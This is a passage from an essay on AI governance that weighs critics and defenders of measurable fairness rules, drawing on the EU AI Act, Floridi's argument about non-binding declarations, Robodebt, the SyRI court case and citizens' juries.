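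Evers's evidence is limited because she studied two companies through their public documents and nobody else checked her choice of themes. She also says she can't prove that the draft law caused the change, and companies would in any case write more specifically about a detailed legal text than about a set of principles. Still, the direction of the change is awkward for the critics, because economic interests were hardest to see when the rules were vague and became easier to see once a draft set out testable duties.

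However, Evers also found that the Commission's idea of unfairness narrowed as it wrote the law, which supports the critics. The 2019 guidelines covered market practices and human prejudice as well as technical bias, but the 2021 draft dealt mainly with flaws in data. Microsoft pointed out that better data alone would not produce fairness, although Evers suspects that it mainly wanted looser rules.

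The rules for general-purpose models have a similar gap. The computing threshold picks out companies that can afford very large training runs, but market concentration isn't among the four risks that the Code of Practice requires those companies to always consider. The EU can reply that other laws, including the Digital Markets Act, deal with market power. That division of labour is reasonable if competition authorities do examine concentration in the AI market.

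Measurement doesn't remove interests from a dispute in any case, as the fight over the Kings River dam showed.

### The appearance of protection

Another criticism is that weak rules can be worse than none. In the 2026 paper *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi makes this argument mainly about international declarations. Twenty-eight governments signed one at Bletchley Park in 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each was presented as historic, but none was binding. Floridi compares this to printing money, because each unenforced declaration lowers the value of the next, until companies and governments learn that they can sign without changing anything.

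He thinks the damage differs between the public and campaigners. Members of the public see the activity and reasonably assume that someone is protecting them, so they put less pressure on politicians. Campaigners don't make this assumption, but they spend their limited time on panels and drafts, and governments can answer their demands for real rules by saying that work is already under way. Campaign groups with small budgets that follow the European standards committee may recognise this problem.

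Floridi offers a test for whether a declaration prepares the way for law or replaces it. He looks for a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding instrument, duties for named actors, and some form of monitoring. NIST's framework has a review date but none of the other three, so by this test it looks much more like a replacement. However, Texas and Colorado later wrote NIST's guidance into their laws, which the test would not have predicted.

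His historical evidence is also open to question. He writes that from 2004 to 2019 technology companies produced codes and ethics boards, several of which he advised, that achieved little. But binding EU laws followed, so this history suggests that self-regulation may have delayed regulation rather than prevented it. He also cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, as a harm in a country that had adopted AI ethics principles. Robodebt began years before Australia published those principles in November 2019, so they can't have given its first victims a false sense of security.

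Floridi treats the AI Act as a partial exception because it has duties, authorities and fines, but part of his worry still applies. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 to great publicity, but its main requirements for hiring software don't start until December 2027. Until then, an applicant who has heard that Europe regulates AI could easily believe that the software sorting her CV already has to meet those requirements.

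### The defenders' own case

Defenders of measurement also make their own case, which begins with enforcement. An inspector can't fine a company for being insufficiently fair unless someone has specified what fairness requires and what would count as evidence of a breach. Without those specifications, the inspector either does nothing or acts on a personal opinion that the company can challenge in court. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* quotes Paul Nemitz, a Commission official, who argued that "unenforceable ethics codes or self-regulation" could not resolve the conflicts between companies and the public. Evers's study supports him, perhaps unintentionally. Google and Microsoft could comfortably endorse openness until a draft law specified which data they would have to hand over.

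The defenders also argue that unaided judgment hides bias, even from the people who exercise it. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs, randomly giving each applicant a name common among either white or Black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50% more replies. A recruiter could probably have given a respectable reason for each rejection, and many recruiters may have believed their reasons. The pattern was visible only in the count of replies across many CVs. This is a serious problem for relying on moral reflection instead of tests, because a conscientious recruiter could reflect at length on one CV and never find the bias.

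Obermeyer and colleagues needed numbers to find the bias in American hospitals' software too. But Robodebt shows that a number can also conceal harm. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six:

average income: A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

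actual income while claiming: A$0

The system would treat this person as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight and demand repayment of benefits they were entitled to. The annual figure was correct, but it was a poor measure of income in any one fortnight. An official who looked at the payslips would have seen this at once. Porter's welfare office, where officials favour people like themselves, is a good argument for rules, but Robodebt suggests that people should also be able to challenge the results.

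### What the critics would do instead

Unver proposes citizens' panels within sandboxes but offers no evidence that they would work. Two citizens' juries held in England in 2019 provide a little. The juries, with 18 members each, spent five days considering whether an AI system should be more accurate or easier to explain. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, they preferred accuracy. For other uses, such as screening job applicants, they valued explanation at least as highly. The AI Act leaves these trade-offs to providers, but here people without technical training made them sensibly and differently for each use. The British data protection regulator, which helped to commission the juries, drew on their findings for its guidance but did not have to follow them.

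Participation without deliberation is worth much less, as the online poll on the name "super intelligence" showed.

For standards, Unver wants open records of the debate and guaranteed places for representatives of the public interest. Funding evidently gets such representatives onto committees, as the consumer experts on the AI committee show. It is harder to tell whether funding changes the standards, because the committee's working documents are confidential. Open records would be a useful first reform because they would let outsiders find out whether the other reforms worked. Guaranteed places would achieve less if the people who filled them still had no vote.

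Delacroix and Wagner propose building professional institutions for people who work with data, like those in medicine. They examine a Quebec bill that brought computing into the regulated profession of engineering, with licensing requirements. Licensed engineers can appeal to a professional body if they refuse to release a dangerous system, and may lose their licence if they release it. But professional bodies also consist of experts, so this would do more for moral reasoning than for democracy.

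Laux and colleagues favour disclosure without a pass mark, which New York City has in effect tried. Few audits appeared under its law, but the law was easy to avoid and the city barely enforced it, so a stricter one might do better. So far, disclosure has more clearly helped researchers, such as Gerchick and colleagues, than applicants.

Rights of action have the best record. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to combine personal data and look for welfare fraud. Civil-society groups and a trade union had brought the case. The government wouldn't disclose how SyRI assessed risk, and the court held that the law authorizing the system was too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. The claimants won without presenting an error rate, and the court considered whether the state should be using the system in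 this form.

Individuals have won cases too. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The Court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used the data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. Judges may well read Article 86 of the AI Act the same way. But the customer had to fight for years to find out why the company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month.
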